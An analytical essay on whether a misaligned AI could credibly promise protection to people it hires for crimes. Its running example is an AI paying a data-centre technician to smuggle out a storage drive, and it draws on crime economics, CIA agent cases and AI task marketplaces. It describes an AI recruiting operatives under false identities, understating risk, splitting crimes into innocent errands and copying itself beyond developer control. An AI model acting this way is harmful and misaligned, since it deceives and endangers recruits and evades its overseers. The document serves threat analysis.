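# Whether a misaligned AI could credibly promise safety to human operatives

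## What a promise of safety contains and when it can be believed

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose such an AI writes to a data centre technician and offers him $5,000 to carry a storage drive out in his bag. He answers that this is theft and that he could go to prison. The AI replies, "You will be safe."

The AI turns to the technician because software cannot carry physical objects. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around 2023 that an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as the North Korean government does, and use it to hire people online under false pretences (*Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). This has become easier since then. Krook (2026) observes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal with little supervision, can already hire people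 through freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr and Upwork once a user has given it card details or a login.

If the technician agrees, he becomes an operative, meaning a person who carries out risky or illegal tasks for a recruiter, knowingly or not. The recruiter is whoever makes the offer, whether an intelligence agency, a criminal group or an AI. The handler is the person or system that directs the operative afterwards. A promise of safety is a commitment to prevent or limit the consequences for an operative if the authorities discover him.

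Such a promise is credible when the operative has good reason to expect the recruiter to keep it, either because the recruiter is able and motivated to or because something binds the recruiter to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a looser definition, on which a commitment is credible when other actors believe the promiser will follow through. The difference matters here because a worthless promise, if the technician believes it, gets the drive out of the building just as well as a sound one.

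Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether the recruiter can deliver the protection, whether it will do so once the operative has served, and whether the operative cares about protection or checks that it exists. The third matters because a recruiter whose recruits never ask for protection doesn't need to be able to provide any. Nobody has documented an AI that made such a promise and kept it, so the evidence has to come from human recruiters, from cases in 2026 in which AI agents hired people or acted under false identities, and from arguments about whether an AI would keep its word.

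### What "safe" would have to mean

The promise "You will be safe" does not specify a service, which helps the recruiter because the technician cannot easily complain that it was not delivered. The promise could cover six things.

A promise of safety can include money beyond the fee: bail, fines, lost wages, and support for a family while the earner is in prison. It can also include concealment, which means keeping investigators from finding out what happened or connecting it to the technician. An AI recruiter might be able to promise more credibly than a human to erase the evidence it holds itself, in its messages and payment records. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an AI that credibly commits itself to erasing private information, which people cannot do because they cannot forget at will. The technician would still have to find out whether the AI had bound itself,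 and erasing its own records would not remove the data centre's camera footage or the records held by his bank and phone company.

If concealment fails, he needs legal defence, with a competent lawyer and somebody to pay the bill. A good lawyer may shorten a sentence or win an acquittal, but nobody can honestly guarantee either. Influence over the authorities would help him more. Someone inside the police, a prosecutor's office or a government could get the case dropped, slow it down or soften the outcome, but this requires a relationship with people who have that power, and they need some reason to use it for a data-centre technician.

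The remaining parts, extraction and resettlement, apply when the operative can no longer stay where he is. Extraction means moving him out of reach of the authorities. (Intelligence services call this "exfiltration", but AI researchers use that word for the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.) Resettlement means giving him a home, an income and legal status elsewhere. He needs both, because extraction alone would leave him a fugitive with no right to work.

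An AI with money could plausibly supply the first of these and pay for a lawyer. The others depend increasingly on people and institutions it does not control, and legal status depends on a government.

### Why protection is harder to promise than pay

The technician can insist on seeing the $5,000 before he picks up the drive, and then he doesn't have to trust the AI about the money. Shulman made a similar point to Patel about a misaligned AI offering a government technology in return for infrastructure. He said there would be trust issues, but the AI could hand over some things with "verifiable immediate benefits". Unlike a fee, protection mostly can't be delivered in advance, because no one can rescue the technician from a danger he isn't in yet.

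The recruiter has to provide protection later, perhaps years later, and only if something goes wrong. The protection may then have to last for life, since a resettled operative will always need an income and a legal right to stay. The recruiter also has to spend the most on the technician when he is least useful. By the time he needs help, he has lost his job and his access to the building, and the police may be watching him, so any contact could lead them to the recruiter.

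Bargaining theory has a general version of this problem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines whether humans can stay better off than they were before AI simply because AI systems need them. It draws on the established idea in the theory of conflict that when one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe its promise to honour the present bargain once it can force a better one. In the paper's two-period model, humans can halt the AI's development after the first period, and they do so if the later bargain would leave them worse off. Sometimes both sides then lose a deal that could have suited them. This loss would be prevented if the AI could bind itself in advance to the later terms, and Mohseni argues that a binding device is most likely to work if the parties build it while humans still have leverage.

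Human leverage in this model depends on what the AI needs from humans and what it would lose if bargaining failed. The technician starts with a good deal of the first kind, because the AI needs the drive. Once he has delivered it, his only leverage is what he could tell the police. Even his starting position may be weak, because a data centre employs more than one technician, and Mohseni also finds that suppliers whom the AI can replace with identical ones get no more than they would have had without an agreement. The model concerns whole populations of humans and AI systems, so it proves nothing about a single case, but the technician loses leverage after delivery whether or not the model applies.

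These problems arise even if the recruiter is honest. An AI that intends to protect the technician still has to show him that it differs from one that does not, and both will make the same promise. Shulman said of the promises an AI might make to a threatened government that they "might even be true, they might not", and the technician is no better placed to tell. A recruiter can also avoid keeping its promise by deciding afterwards that the operative broke the terms by being careless or talking. A fee paid in advance leaves much less room for such disputes.

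An AI might still have reasons to keep such a promise. If it expects to recruit again, it has a reason to be seen looking after its people, and supporting one technician would be a tiny expense for a very powerful AI. Shulman thought that such an AI could argue that treating its helpers well "wouldn't be that costly". But he also recalled the local groups who joined the conquistadors against the Aztec empire and were then gradually subjugated themselves. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It essay by staff of the research institute MIRI, argues that an AI far stronger than humans would have no practical reason to keep its word.

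### When a recruit says yes

*Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1974), offers a starting point for working out how much protection the technician has to believe in before he picks up the drive. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. The expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U is the value the person places on each outcome. For someone who is neutral about risk, and so values a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 equally, this simplifies to Y − pf.

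Now add protection. Let B be the payment, p the chance the recruit gives to getting caught, L what he would lose in that case, and k the chance he gives to the protection working. The loss then reaches him with probability p(1 − k), and a self-interested recruit with nothing better to do accepts when

B > p(1 − k)L

L covers more than fines. Becker measures the cost of a prison term as the prisoner's forgone earnings plus the value he places on the lost consumption and freedom, so the same sentence costs more to someone who earns more. For car theft in Minnesota, a textbook chapter from Macmillan values 27 months in prison at $81,000 of lost income. It multiplies this by probabilities of 0.21 and 0.91 to get an expected punishment of $15,479, so stealing a $20,000 car looks worthwhile. A technician with a career would lose far more than $81,000, as the chapter says many people would once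 separation from family and the difficulty of finding work afterwards are counted.

Suppose he thinks he would lose $200,000 if caught and puts the chance of getting caught at 30%. Without protection, his expected loss is $60,000, for a fee of $5,000. To bring the expected loss below the fee, he has to believe the protection is more than about 92% likely to work. The table keeps the fee and the $200,000 loss fixed and varies only his estimated chance of getting caught.

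| Believed chance of getting caught (p) | Expected loss without protection | Belief in protection needed (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $60,000 | above about 92% |
| 10% | $20,000 | above 75% |
| 5% | $10,000 | above 50% |
| 2% | $4,000 | none |

The 92% threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because k is the probability that the recruiter both can and will protect the technician. If he is 95% sure that it can, and 95% sure that it will if it can, k is only about 90%. His expected loss from accepting is then $5,850, so he should refuse.

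Even if the protection works, the operative may still lose too much for the deal to be worthwhile. The most he can lose if caught, with the protection in place, is about $16,700, which is the fee divided by the chance of getting caught. If he escapes to a foreign country but loses his career and most contact with his family, his loss would probably be greater than that.

In the last row of the table he needs no protection. He thinks the chance of getting caught is 2%, expects to lose $4,000, and takes the $5,000 even if he is certain that the AI will abandon him. A recruiter therefore has two ways to get the drive. It can make the promise believable, which takes lawyers, safe houses, a friendly government or a record of looking after people. Or it can make the danger seem small, which may take no more than a confident remark that nobody searches bags at that door. The second way needs far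 fewer resources and leaves the recruiter with no promise to keep. It can work because the recruit acts on his own estimate of the risk, which FindLaw's summary of Becker's formula calls the "subjective probability" of being caught and convicted. The people whom Russia and Iran have hired online provide some evidence that recruits do set it too low.

More money can also make up for a doubtful promise. A fee just above $30,000 is enough if the technician thinks there is a 50% chance he will be protected, rising to just above $60,000 if he thinks there is no chance. *Making deals with early schemers* applies the same reasoning to the reverse case, in which humans make offers to a misaligned AI that is too weak to take over. The humans have to offer better terms because the AI will doubt that they will follow through.

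The technician's belief in the protection also depends on who he thinks is recruiting him. In false-flag recruitment, the recruiter pretends to act for a different organisation. An AI that posed as an intelligence service would benefit from whatever reputation that service has for rescuing its agents. The technician might then reason carefully about k but base his reasoning on the wrong recruiter.

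Attitudes to risk also change these figures. Becker cites 1960s estimates, based on state-level data for seven felonies in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, at least within the range observed. If recruits resemble them, they would accept somewhat less than 92%, and a chance of escaping punishment altogether would tempt them more than an equivalent cut in the sentence. The estimates are old and cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence about recruits, but they give a recruiter one more reason to talk about not getting caught and say little about lawyers.

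### People the rule does not describe

Becker's approach can still apply to technicians, even though few of them would write down an inequality, because Becker says it does not assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. It is harder to apply to people who are not weighing a fee against a danger at all.

Someone who believes in the AI's cause or has fallen in love with it might carry the drive without being paid. An economist can count the satisfaction as part of the payment, and Becker's Y does include "psychic" income. But then nobody can measure B, and any act fits the rule. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise". Police arrested him in palace grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was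 part of the reason he acted. Chail had a mental illness and brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so his case is weak evidence of what an AI could talk an ordinary employee into. It does show that a man took an enormous risk without payment or an offer of protection.

A threat gives the technician something to lose by refusing. If he would pay more than $55,000 to avoid what the AI threatens, that amount plus the $5,000 exceeds the full $60,000 of expected loss, and he carries the drive without any protection.

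An operative who does not know he is helping with a crime has no such comparison to make. Krook describes how an AI agent could split a crime into errands that are each legal and give each to a different person, none of whom can see the whole. English law calls such a person an innocent agent and does not convict him, because he lacks the intent that the offence requires. A promise of safety would alert a courier who thinks he is delivering an ordinary parcel that something is wrong, so a sensible recruiter would not make one. The courier's legal position is secure only while he is really ignorant. Krook notes that people who suspect a crime and choose not to ask may, by that choice, have the required intent.

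## What the CIA promised its agents and what they received

A recruit who does weigh the danger has to judge how far he can rely on a recruiter's protection. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is a useful benchmark because it has most of what an AI recruiter would lack, including officers around the world and a government that can issue passports. The CIA calls the foreigners who spy for it agents, and the employees who recruit and direct them case officers. Its files are secret, so outsiders don't know how often it protects its agents. But enough detail about a few cases has become public to show which kinds of protection it provided, and to whom.

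### A promise that no court will enforce

A married couple who sued the CIA as John and Jane Doe gave an unusually detailed account of what it promised them. The US Supreme Court's unanimous opinion in *Tenet v. Doe* (Rehnquist, 2005) takes the facts from their complaint, because the government would neither confirm nor deny them. The couple said that they came from a country that was then an enemy of the United States, and that John Doe was one of its senior diplomats. By their account, when they asked to defect, CIA officers persuaded them to stay at their posts and spy for a set period, promising in return to bring them to America and "ensure financial and personal security for life".

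By the couple's own account, the CIA kept much of this promise. After their years of dangerous work, it helped them defect under new names and false backgrounds, and they became American citizens. It paid them a living stipend and helped the husband find a job in Washington State. The CIA reduced the stipend as his salary rose, and he eventually agreed that it would stop while he was working. In 1997, his employer laid him off after a merger. He could not find another job, which he blamed on the CIA's restrictions on the work he could take, and the couple asked the agency for help.

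They said that the CIA first wrote back that it regretted no longer having the money, and later told them that "the benefits previously provided were adequate for the services rendered". They appealed to the agency's director and to a panel of its former officials, and lost both times. A recruiter has not really promised support for life if it can decide for itself when it has paid enough.

The couple's lawsuit depended on a precedent involving a Civil War spy, William Lloyd. His estate claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in 1861 to spy behind Confederate lines and that the government still owed him money. In Totten v. United States (1876), the Supreme Court accepted that a president could make a binding contract with a spy, but held that no court could hear a claim for breaking it, because both sides had agreed to keep the relationship secret forever and a trial would expose it.

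The Does tried to avoid this rule by arguing that the CIA had denied them a fair review and could not go back on a promise they had relied on. They did not sue for breach of contract. The lower courts let part of the case proceed. The federal appeals court thought a judge could handle any secrets as they came up by using the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold particular evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed. Rehnquist wrote that under Totten, courts must dismiss any claim that depends on proving a secret espionage relationship, whatever legal theory the spy relies on. He quoted an earlier warning that even a small risk of a court exposing one source could make others "close up like a clam".

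The rule therefore protects agents as a group by denying each of them a remedy. The Court did not decide whether the CIA had made the promise or broken it. But Rehnquist noted that nothing in the statute or regulations the couple cited required the agency to support them, so they might well have lost even if a court had heard their case.

The government's lawyers went further in *Tenet v. Doe*, their brief to the Court, arguing that an agent in trouble abroad has no claim to be acknowledged (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2004). They said that if the couple's own government had caught them spying, the CIA could properly have refused to say whether it knew them. They also praised the rule for discouraging "graymail", in which a former agent threatens to reveal secrets in a lawsuit unless the agency settles. The data centre technician would keep some of this leverage over an AI, since a court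 would be willing to hear his evidence against it, but he could use it only by admitting the theft.

Clement and colleagues pointed out that the CIA cannot sue either, for example when an agent takes its money and fabricates intelligence. They also said that agents without access to a court can negotiate for payment up front, take a dispute to the CIA's Inspector General, and count on the agency's wish to keep a reputation for honouring its commitments. Payment up front does little for someone who may need rescuing years later, and the Does had already lost two internal appeals, which leaves agents relying on the CIA's concern for its reputation. An operative who stole for an AI would depend on something similar, because courts do not enforce contracts to commit crimes.

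### Six Iranian informants

The Does reached America, but other informants did not get out. Schectman and Sharafedin (2022), two Reuters journalists, spent a year investigating what happened to such informants. They interviewed six men whom Iran had convicted of spying between 2009 and 2015, and checked their stories against Iranian records, press reports and people who knew them. They also spoke to ten former US intelligence officials with knowledge of operations in Iran, none of whom confirmed that any of the six had worked for the CIA. The agency would not discuss the cases, but denied failing to work as hard as possible to protect its sources.

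One of the men, an engineer named Gholamreza Hosseini, wrote to the CIA through its public website in 2007. He said officers met him seven times over three years, in Dubai, Malaysia and Thailand. At one meeting they asked him to promise in writing not to give his information to any other government. Two former officials told Reuters that the CIA does this to make informants feel more committed. When Hosseini said he was missing his daughter's third birthday, an officer bought her a teddy bear. "I felt that I had joined the team," he said.

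The CIA also gave Hosseini a football news website with a hidden window for sending messages. Two independent specialists examined an archived copy for Reuters and found that the hidden function could be identified from the page's code. One of them located more than 350 sites with the same system. Many had neighbouring internet addresses because the CIA had bought space for them in bulk, so if Iran found one, it could find others. The specialists thought the flaw might have exposed at least 20 more informants in Iran and possibly hundreds in other countries. Hosseini was the only one of the six who said he had used the system, so it probably explains his arrest in late 2010 but not the arrests of the other five.

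Mohammad Aghaei, a former member of a religious militia, blamed his arrest on where he met the CIA. In 2011 he walked into the US consulate in Istanbul to ask the CIA for money for an Iranian dissident he knew. The officer he met was more interested in his relatives in Iran's security forces. She gave him $2,000 for travel and told him to return to the consulate when he had gathered information about Iranian commanders. A former official said the CIA had known for a year that Iranian operatives were watching the building. Iran arrested Aghaei that December. Another former officer explained that most volunteers produce nothing useful or are double agents, so arranging a safer meeting place for a new volunteer can seem like too much trouble.

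The third man Reuters profiled ran a travel agency and had won the right to apply for a US green card. He said that an American who claimed to be a consular officer drew him into a series of meetings and began asking about Iran's defence industry. He broke off contact, but Iran arrested him in 2015 and he spent seven years in prison. Reuters could not confirm his meetings or Aghaei's, but five former officials confirmed that CIA officers pose as consular staff and use the prospect of a visa to get information from applicants.

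The six men served between five and ten years in prison. Four stayed in Iran after their release, where the authorities could arrest them again, and two became stateless refugees, one in Turkey and one in Switzerland. None had received help from the United States, and most had not found a way to ask. The CIA had given Hosseini a secret telephone number to call from abroad and told him he could also ask for help at any US consulate. After almost ten years in prison, he had forgotten the number and was afraid Iranian intelligence would see him walk into a consulate. He was supporting his family on less than $250 a month, about a tenth of what he used to earn.

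Former officials gave Reuters two reasons for not contacting such men. Someone released from an Iranian prison may be working for Iran, and if he isn't, a message from the CIA could send him back. That may be a sincere judgement about his safety, but an agency that had lost interest in him would say the same thing, and he can't tell which is true.

The men admitted that their handlers had never firmly promised to help if Iran caught them, yet all six had believed that help would come. Their admission is credible because it weakens their case against the CIA. The agency thus got the benefit of a promise of safety without making one. The interviews show that people will take a very serious risk because they expect protection that nobody has offered them. They don't show how often the CIA abandons informants, since Reuters spoke only to men whom Iran had caught.

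### The colonel whom the CIA got out

The CIA did rescue Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish General Staff. He volunteered in 1972, according to the CIA's *Preparing for Martial Law*, and gave the agency thousands of pieces of information about the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. A report in The Independent put the total at more than 35,000 pages of documents. Keller (2017) writes in *Kukliński* that many in US intelligence considered him one of their best-placed spies in the Eastern Bloc.

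On 2 November 1981, a superior summoned Kukliński to a meeting and told the officers present that someone had been leaking information to the Americans. Kukliński joined in condemning the traitor. He then sent his handlers a message, quoted in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *The Spy Who Really Came In From the Cold*: "I urgently request instructions for evacuating from the country myself and my family." The United States got him out of Poland that month. Newspapers reported in the 1980s that he and his family were living in America under new identities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poland Claims CIA Mole Warned U.S. of Plans to Impose Martial Law*.

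Parts of the operation remain secret, according to *Duty not treason*, an account on the Polish history site Przystanek Historia, but the public record shows much of what the rescue required. Kukliński had a secure way to ask for help and learned of the danger before anyone could arrest him. The CIA was able to get him and his family out of Poland, though he feared the border was already closed to him. The US government then gave them a place to live and new names.

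Hosseini had none of this in 2010, and former officers told Schectman and Sharafedin that the difference reflects how the CIA ranks its sources. Senior officials and scientists with continuing access to important secrets get regular pay and custom communication tools. If a foreign government executes one, the CIA may track down the family years later and give them a million dollars and a medal. Informants who know only a fragment of a secret usually get no commitment of help, and the CIA intended its mass-produced websites for them. The CIA almost never tells a source exactly how it ranks him, and the ranking can change.

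Resettlement is even scarcer. Three former officers told Reuters that the CIA has only about 100 visas a year for its spies worldwide. The law behind these visas, which Rehnquist describes, admits a limited number of foreigners who might not otherwise qualify. The head of the CIA, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must all agree that admitting the person serves national security or intelligence, so the CIA cannot promise resettlement in America on its own authority.

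The technician with the storage drive resembles Hosseini or Aghaei much more than Kukliński, because he has only one useful thing to deliver.

### What replaces the court

Agents keep working for the CIA although no court will help them, so they must have some other reason to trust it. Clement and colleagues argued that the CIA needs a steady supply of agents, and that people will stop volunteering if it gets a reputation for abandoning them. They took this point from Judge Kleinfeld of the appeals court, who wrote that the Does had "allegedly got stiffed" but still thought their suit was barred.

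This can be written as a simple condition. Let C be the cost of protecting an agent, q the chance that future recruits find out if the agency abandons him, and V the value of the recruits it would then lose. An agency that cares only about results protects him when

C < qV

If supporting an agent's family for life costs $1 million and there is a 5% chance that word of abandoning them would get out, keeping the promise makes financial sense only if the recruits the agency would lose are worth more than $20 million. An agency might easily decide they are worth that much when the agent is a colonel with access to war plans, because other colonels are watching. It is much less likely to decide so for an informant who has only a fragment of information.

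Secrecy makes q smaller. The Does sued under false names, and the ruling in their case makes it harder for the next unhappy agent to be heard. But the agency's enemies have good reason to publicise its failures. Iranian state media reported some of the arrests and portrayed the CIA as inept, and Schectman and Sharafedin thought this could hurt the agency's efforts to rebuild its network in Iran. Successes are harder to publicise because a resettled agent usually has to stay hidden, though Kukliński's story did come out.

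An AI would find it harder to acquire a reputation of this kind. A recruit who reads that an AI abandoned somebody cannot know whether he is dealing with the same one. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, explains how a single AI could run many personas at once, each with its own history and social media profiles. An AI that betrayed an operative under one name could recruit the next under another. The same freedom would make it hard for an honest AI to benefit from keeping its word. V would be close to zero for an AI that needed one drive and then expected to need nobody. An AI that planned to hire people for years, under a name they could check, would have a much better reason to protect them.

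Reputation also depends on the recruiter still existing when the agent needs help. The Does could still appeal to the CIA years after they had stopped spying, although it refused them. A spy's arrest in Tehran does not threaten the CIA's existence, but the technician's arrest could threaten the AI that recruited him. Police will examine his messages and may trace them to the AI, and its developers could then shut it down or retrain it just when he needs its protection. An AI that had copied itself to computers outside its developers' control might survive, but he could not count on that.

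Agents often trust the officer they have met more than the institution. SCSP writes that a person risking his life may need direct human contact that an encrypted app cannot provide. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer at the research organisation RAND, gives a related warning in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He divides what a speaker says into a part that reflects the truth and a part that is pure persuasion, and the listener hears only the two together. The better a speaker is at tailoring words to the listener, the less the listener should be swayed by them. On this reasoning, the technician should heavily discount "You will be safe" if it comes from an AI that has studied what frightens him.

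Hosseini's meetings and the teddy bear gave him confidence that the CIA would look after him, but they were poor evidence that it would. Personal contact can create trust without justifying it, and an AI might be able to imitate enough of that contact to do the same. SCSP expects that an AI could appear on a video call with a realistic face that smiles and nods. However, the AI could not offer a second person who knows what the recruiter did and might one day object. Former officers told Reuters how the CIA treats its lesser sources, whereas an AI's invented colleagues would talk to a journalist only if the AI chose to make them do so.

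Territory and passports are the hardest things for an AI to replace. An AI with money could rent a flat and hire a driver, but it cannot admit an operative to a country or give him the right to work there. It also could not trade a prisoner for him if he were captured, as governments sometimes do for their spies. It would need a government to do these things.

### An AI case officer with a state behind it

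If a government used an AI to recruit and direct agents, the promise of safety would have a different basis. SCSP recommends that American intelligence agencies start testing such systems. Its paper treats the AI as legally an extension of the agency, subject to the same rules as its human officers. A human officer would have to approve each recruitment and any task that put the agent in serious danger, and a named person would answer for what the AI did. In the paper's fictional example, set in 2028, an AI finds a foreign researcher and chats with him online, but an officer takes over once he is willing to talk further.

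If that AI told the researcher he would be safe, the promise would be the agency's. SCSP says that agencies have a duty to get agents and their families out if they are about to be exposed, and to honour promises of money or asylum. It also says that officers should never promise what they cannot deliver, and that even agents who prove dishonest or unhelpful are protected. The six Iranians' accounts are hard to reconcile with that last claim. SCSP sets out ethical principles and drew on workshops with former intelligence officers, so it is better evidence of what agencies think they owe their agents than of what agents get. The researcher would be relying on the same institution that refused the Does, and would get no more help from a court than they did.

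An AI handler might still improve the position of an informant like Aghaei. The CIA gave its lesser informants crude tools and little attention, partly because better tools and closer attention are expensive. SCSP expects an AI to manage hundreds of conversations at once, notice when an agent is under strain and warn him of new risks. Mulligan suggests letting an AI handle the first meeting with volunteers who walk into an embassy or consulate, mainly to spare officers from dangerous visitors. If AI makes careful handling cheap, such informants might get more of it. A misaligned AI could offer its operatives the same kind of attention, but neither it nor the CIA's AI would increase the number of visas available.

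A misaligned AI would have no senior officer to stop it from promising a visa it could not obtain. It could also claim to work for a state. SCSP warns that an agent who learns that he has risked his life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. But if intelligence services start using AI case officers, an agent who discovers that his handler is a machine will no longer be able to conclude that no government is behind it. Asking the CIA would not help him. Clement and colleagues quote a CIA official as saying that the agency won't deny even relationships that do not exist, because if it did, its silence in other cases would amount to a confession. This policy protects real agents, but it would also protect an AI that falsely claimed to be recruiting for the CIA.

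## Payment in cryptocurrency: the RentAHuman marketplace and automatic contracts

An AI recruiter has no embassy and no reputation a recruit could check, but it may have money. People already do paid errands for AI agents, and some payment methods depend very little on the payer's honesty. If money could replace protection, a misaligned AI would not need a government's help.

### How an AI agent hires a person

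RentAHuman is a website where AI agents hire people to do things in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how the site works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches a directory of people by location, skills and hourly rate. The agent then messages someone directly or posts a "bounty", a task with instructions and a price, for people to apply to. The worker does the job and uploads proof, such as a photo stamped with the time or place. The agent checks the proof and releases the payment.

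The site holds the money in escrow until the hirer approves the work. RentAHuman tells hirers on its home page to review the evidence, approve the work and then release the payment. The worker can be fairly confident that the money exists, but the hirer still decides whether the worker has earned it.

The early tasks were small. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another to collect a parcel from a post office. It reports that workers received stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Becher also lists card payments and site credits. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer who signed up writes that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. According to the site, bounties were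 not available in his country.

RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles, which together list over 100 countries, but profiles are free, so their number is a poor measure of how much work there is. In the marketplace's first days, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that it had over 40,000 people and only 46 agents. By March there were about 590,000 workers and 11,300 bounties, according to Becher, and Tani said that people had completed at least 5,500 jobs. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, mentions recording household chores to train robots and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat. Much of this demand comes from AI and robotics companies that want data and use agents to order it.

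Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his labor for $5 an hour, but no agents contacted him. He then applied for tasks himself and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. Every task turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. This was one person's experience soon after the launch, but it fits the imbalance between workers and tasks, which makes it easy for a recruiter on such a site to replace anyone who asks for protection.

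### What 303 listings contained

The most detailed evidence about the tasks comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible bounties, which hirers had posted over about two weeks. Only 13 had prices in cryptocurrency. The site's home page advertised 12,049 bounties that day. A single listing can ask for hundreds of people, and the 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places for workers in total. Mehta and Deshkumar think the site was counting places, but could not confirm it. If they are right, Becher's 11,300 bounties were probably places too, and the number of separate tasks was far smaller.

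The two researchers independently marked each listing as relevant to security or not. They disagreed on 24 and discussed those. If they still disagreed about a listing, they counted it as harmless. Their agreement score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then sorted the suspicious listings into six classes.

| Kind of task | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
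| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following a page for $1, with places for 500 people |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with cryptocurrency exchanges through a referral link |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | Attending job interviews under another person's profile for $60 an hour |
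| Getting around login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

These add up to 35, or about 12% of the listings. But when Mehta and Deshkumar test seven simple screening rules, they count 51 cases of abuse, about 17%, and do not explain the difference. The rules caught all 51 with one false alarm. This probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones.

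Some of the suspicious tasks were very mild, such as two classed as reconnaissance: photographing a glacier, and meeting a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Others were more worrying. One listing asked workers to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. Another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, which Mehta and Deshkumar regard as recruiting people to move criminal money. The interview impostor had to promise "discretion and confidentiality", but none of the suspicious listings that they describe offers the worker any protection in return.

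It is hard to tell how many of these hirers were autonomous agents. The site's identifiers show that 204 listings came through its web pages, 52 through an interface for programs, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. So 99 listings, or 32.7%, came through channels meant for software. That figure excludes programs operating a web browser and includes people running their own scripts, so the share posted by autonomous AI could be higher or lower.

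Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One account, which sometimes used the name "Claude", posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them. Some listings told workers to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that software wrote them and nobody checked. But a person with a script could produce the same bursts and mistake. The researchers found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, and only suggestive evidence of agents doing things their users had not approved. Workers had even less evidence about whether a poster was human, because the site labeled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels.

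The study covers the site's first weeks, and 57% of the listings date from launch week. It had no access to private messages, and a few of its totals conflict. For example, the number of applications is 50,953 in the text but 29,953 in a table. The study is good evidence that people will respond to suspicious offers on such a site, but weak evidence of how common those offers are now.

The escrow protects only workers whom the hirer has formally accepted. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but the hirer never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that hirers often take the work without paying, although some may have closed listings they no longer needed.

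### Taking trust out of the payment

The technician needs assurance that he will receive his $5,000, and the AI needs assurance that it will receive the storage drive. Neither can take the other to court over a theft.

Paying in advance removes the technician's risk of not being paid, but the AI then has to trust him, because he could keep the money and leave the drive where it is.

Paying in stages limits what either side can lose. A courier who gets $1,000 after each of five deliveries is never owed more than $1,000. This suits a long series of errands better than the theft of a drive, which leaves the building only once. The AI could pay the technician $2,500 before the theft and $2,500 after, but he would still have to trust it for the second half, when it no longer needs him.

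Escrow lets the operative see that the money exists and prevents him from taking it without doing the job. But he and the AI both depend on whoever holds the money, and that person must be willing to help with a crime and able to judge whether it has taken place. The holder might also be a police officer. Juels, Kosba and Shi note in *The Ring of Gyges* that police often infiltrate the intermediaries and reputation systems that criminals use.

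A smart contract replaces this person with a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The payer locks money in the program, which pays out automatically when its coded condition is met. Ethereum, a blockchain built for such programs, launched in 2015. Soon afterwards, Juels and colleagues examined whether criminals could use smart contracts to deal with people they did not trust.

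One example from Juels and colleagues is a contract that offers a reward for stealing the secret digital key of a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The contract can check mathematically that a submitted key is genuine and then pay the thief, so the two criminals never need to meet. But the company could cancel its key, making it worthless, and then submit the key itself to collect the reward. Juels and colleagues call a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees either that the crime happens and the criminal gets suitable payment, or that neither happens. They show that a contract can exchange goods for money fairly and still not be commission-fair.

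A program can check a digital key directly, but to confirm a physical event it needs an oracle, a service that brings in information from outside the blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical contract that pays someone to vandalise the Washington Monument by flying a giant red balloon from it. The culprit registers a hidden description of the balloon beforehand, and afterwards an AI model checks whether news reports mention one. This would not work for the technician, because no news report would mention a drive left in a locker. A contract could more easily test files copied from the drive than confirm that the drive had been handed over.

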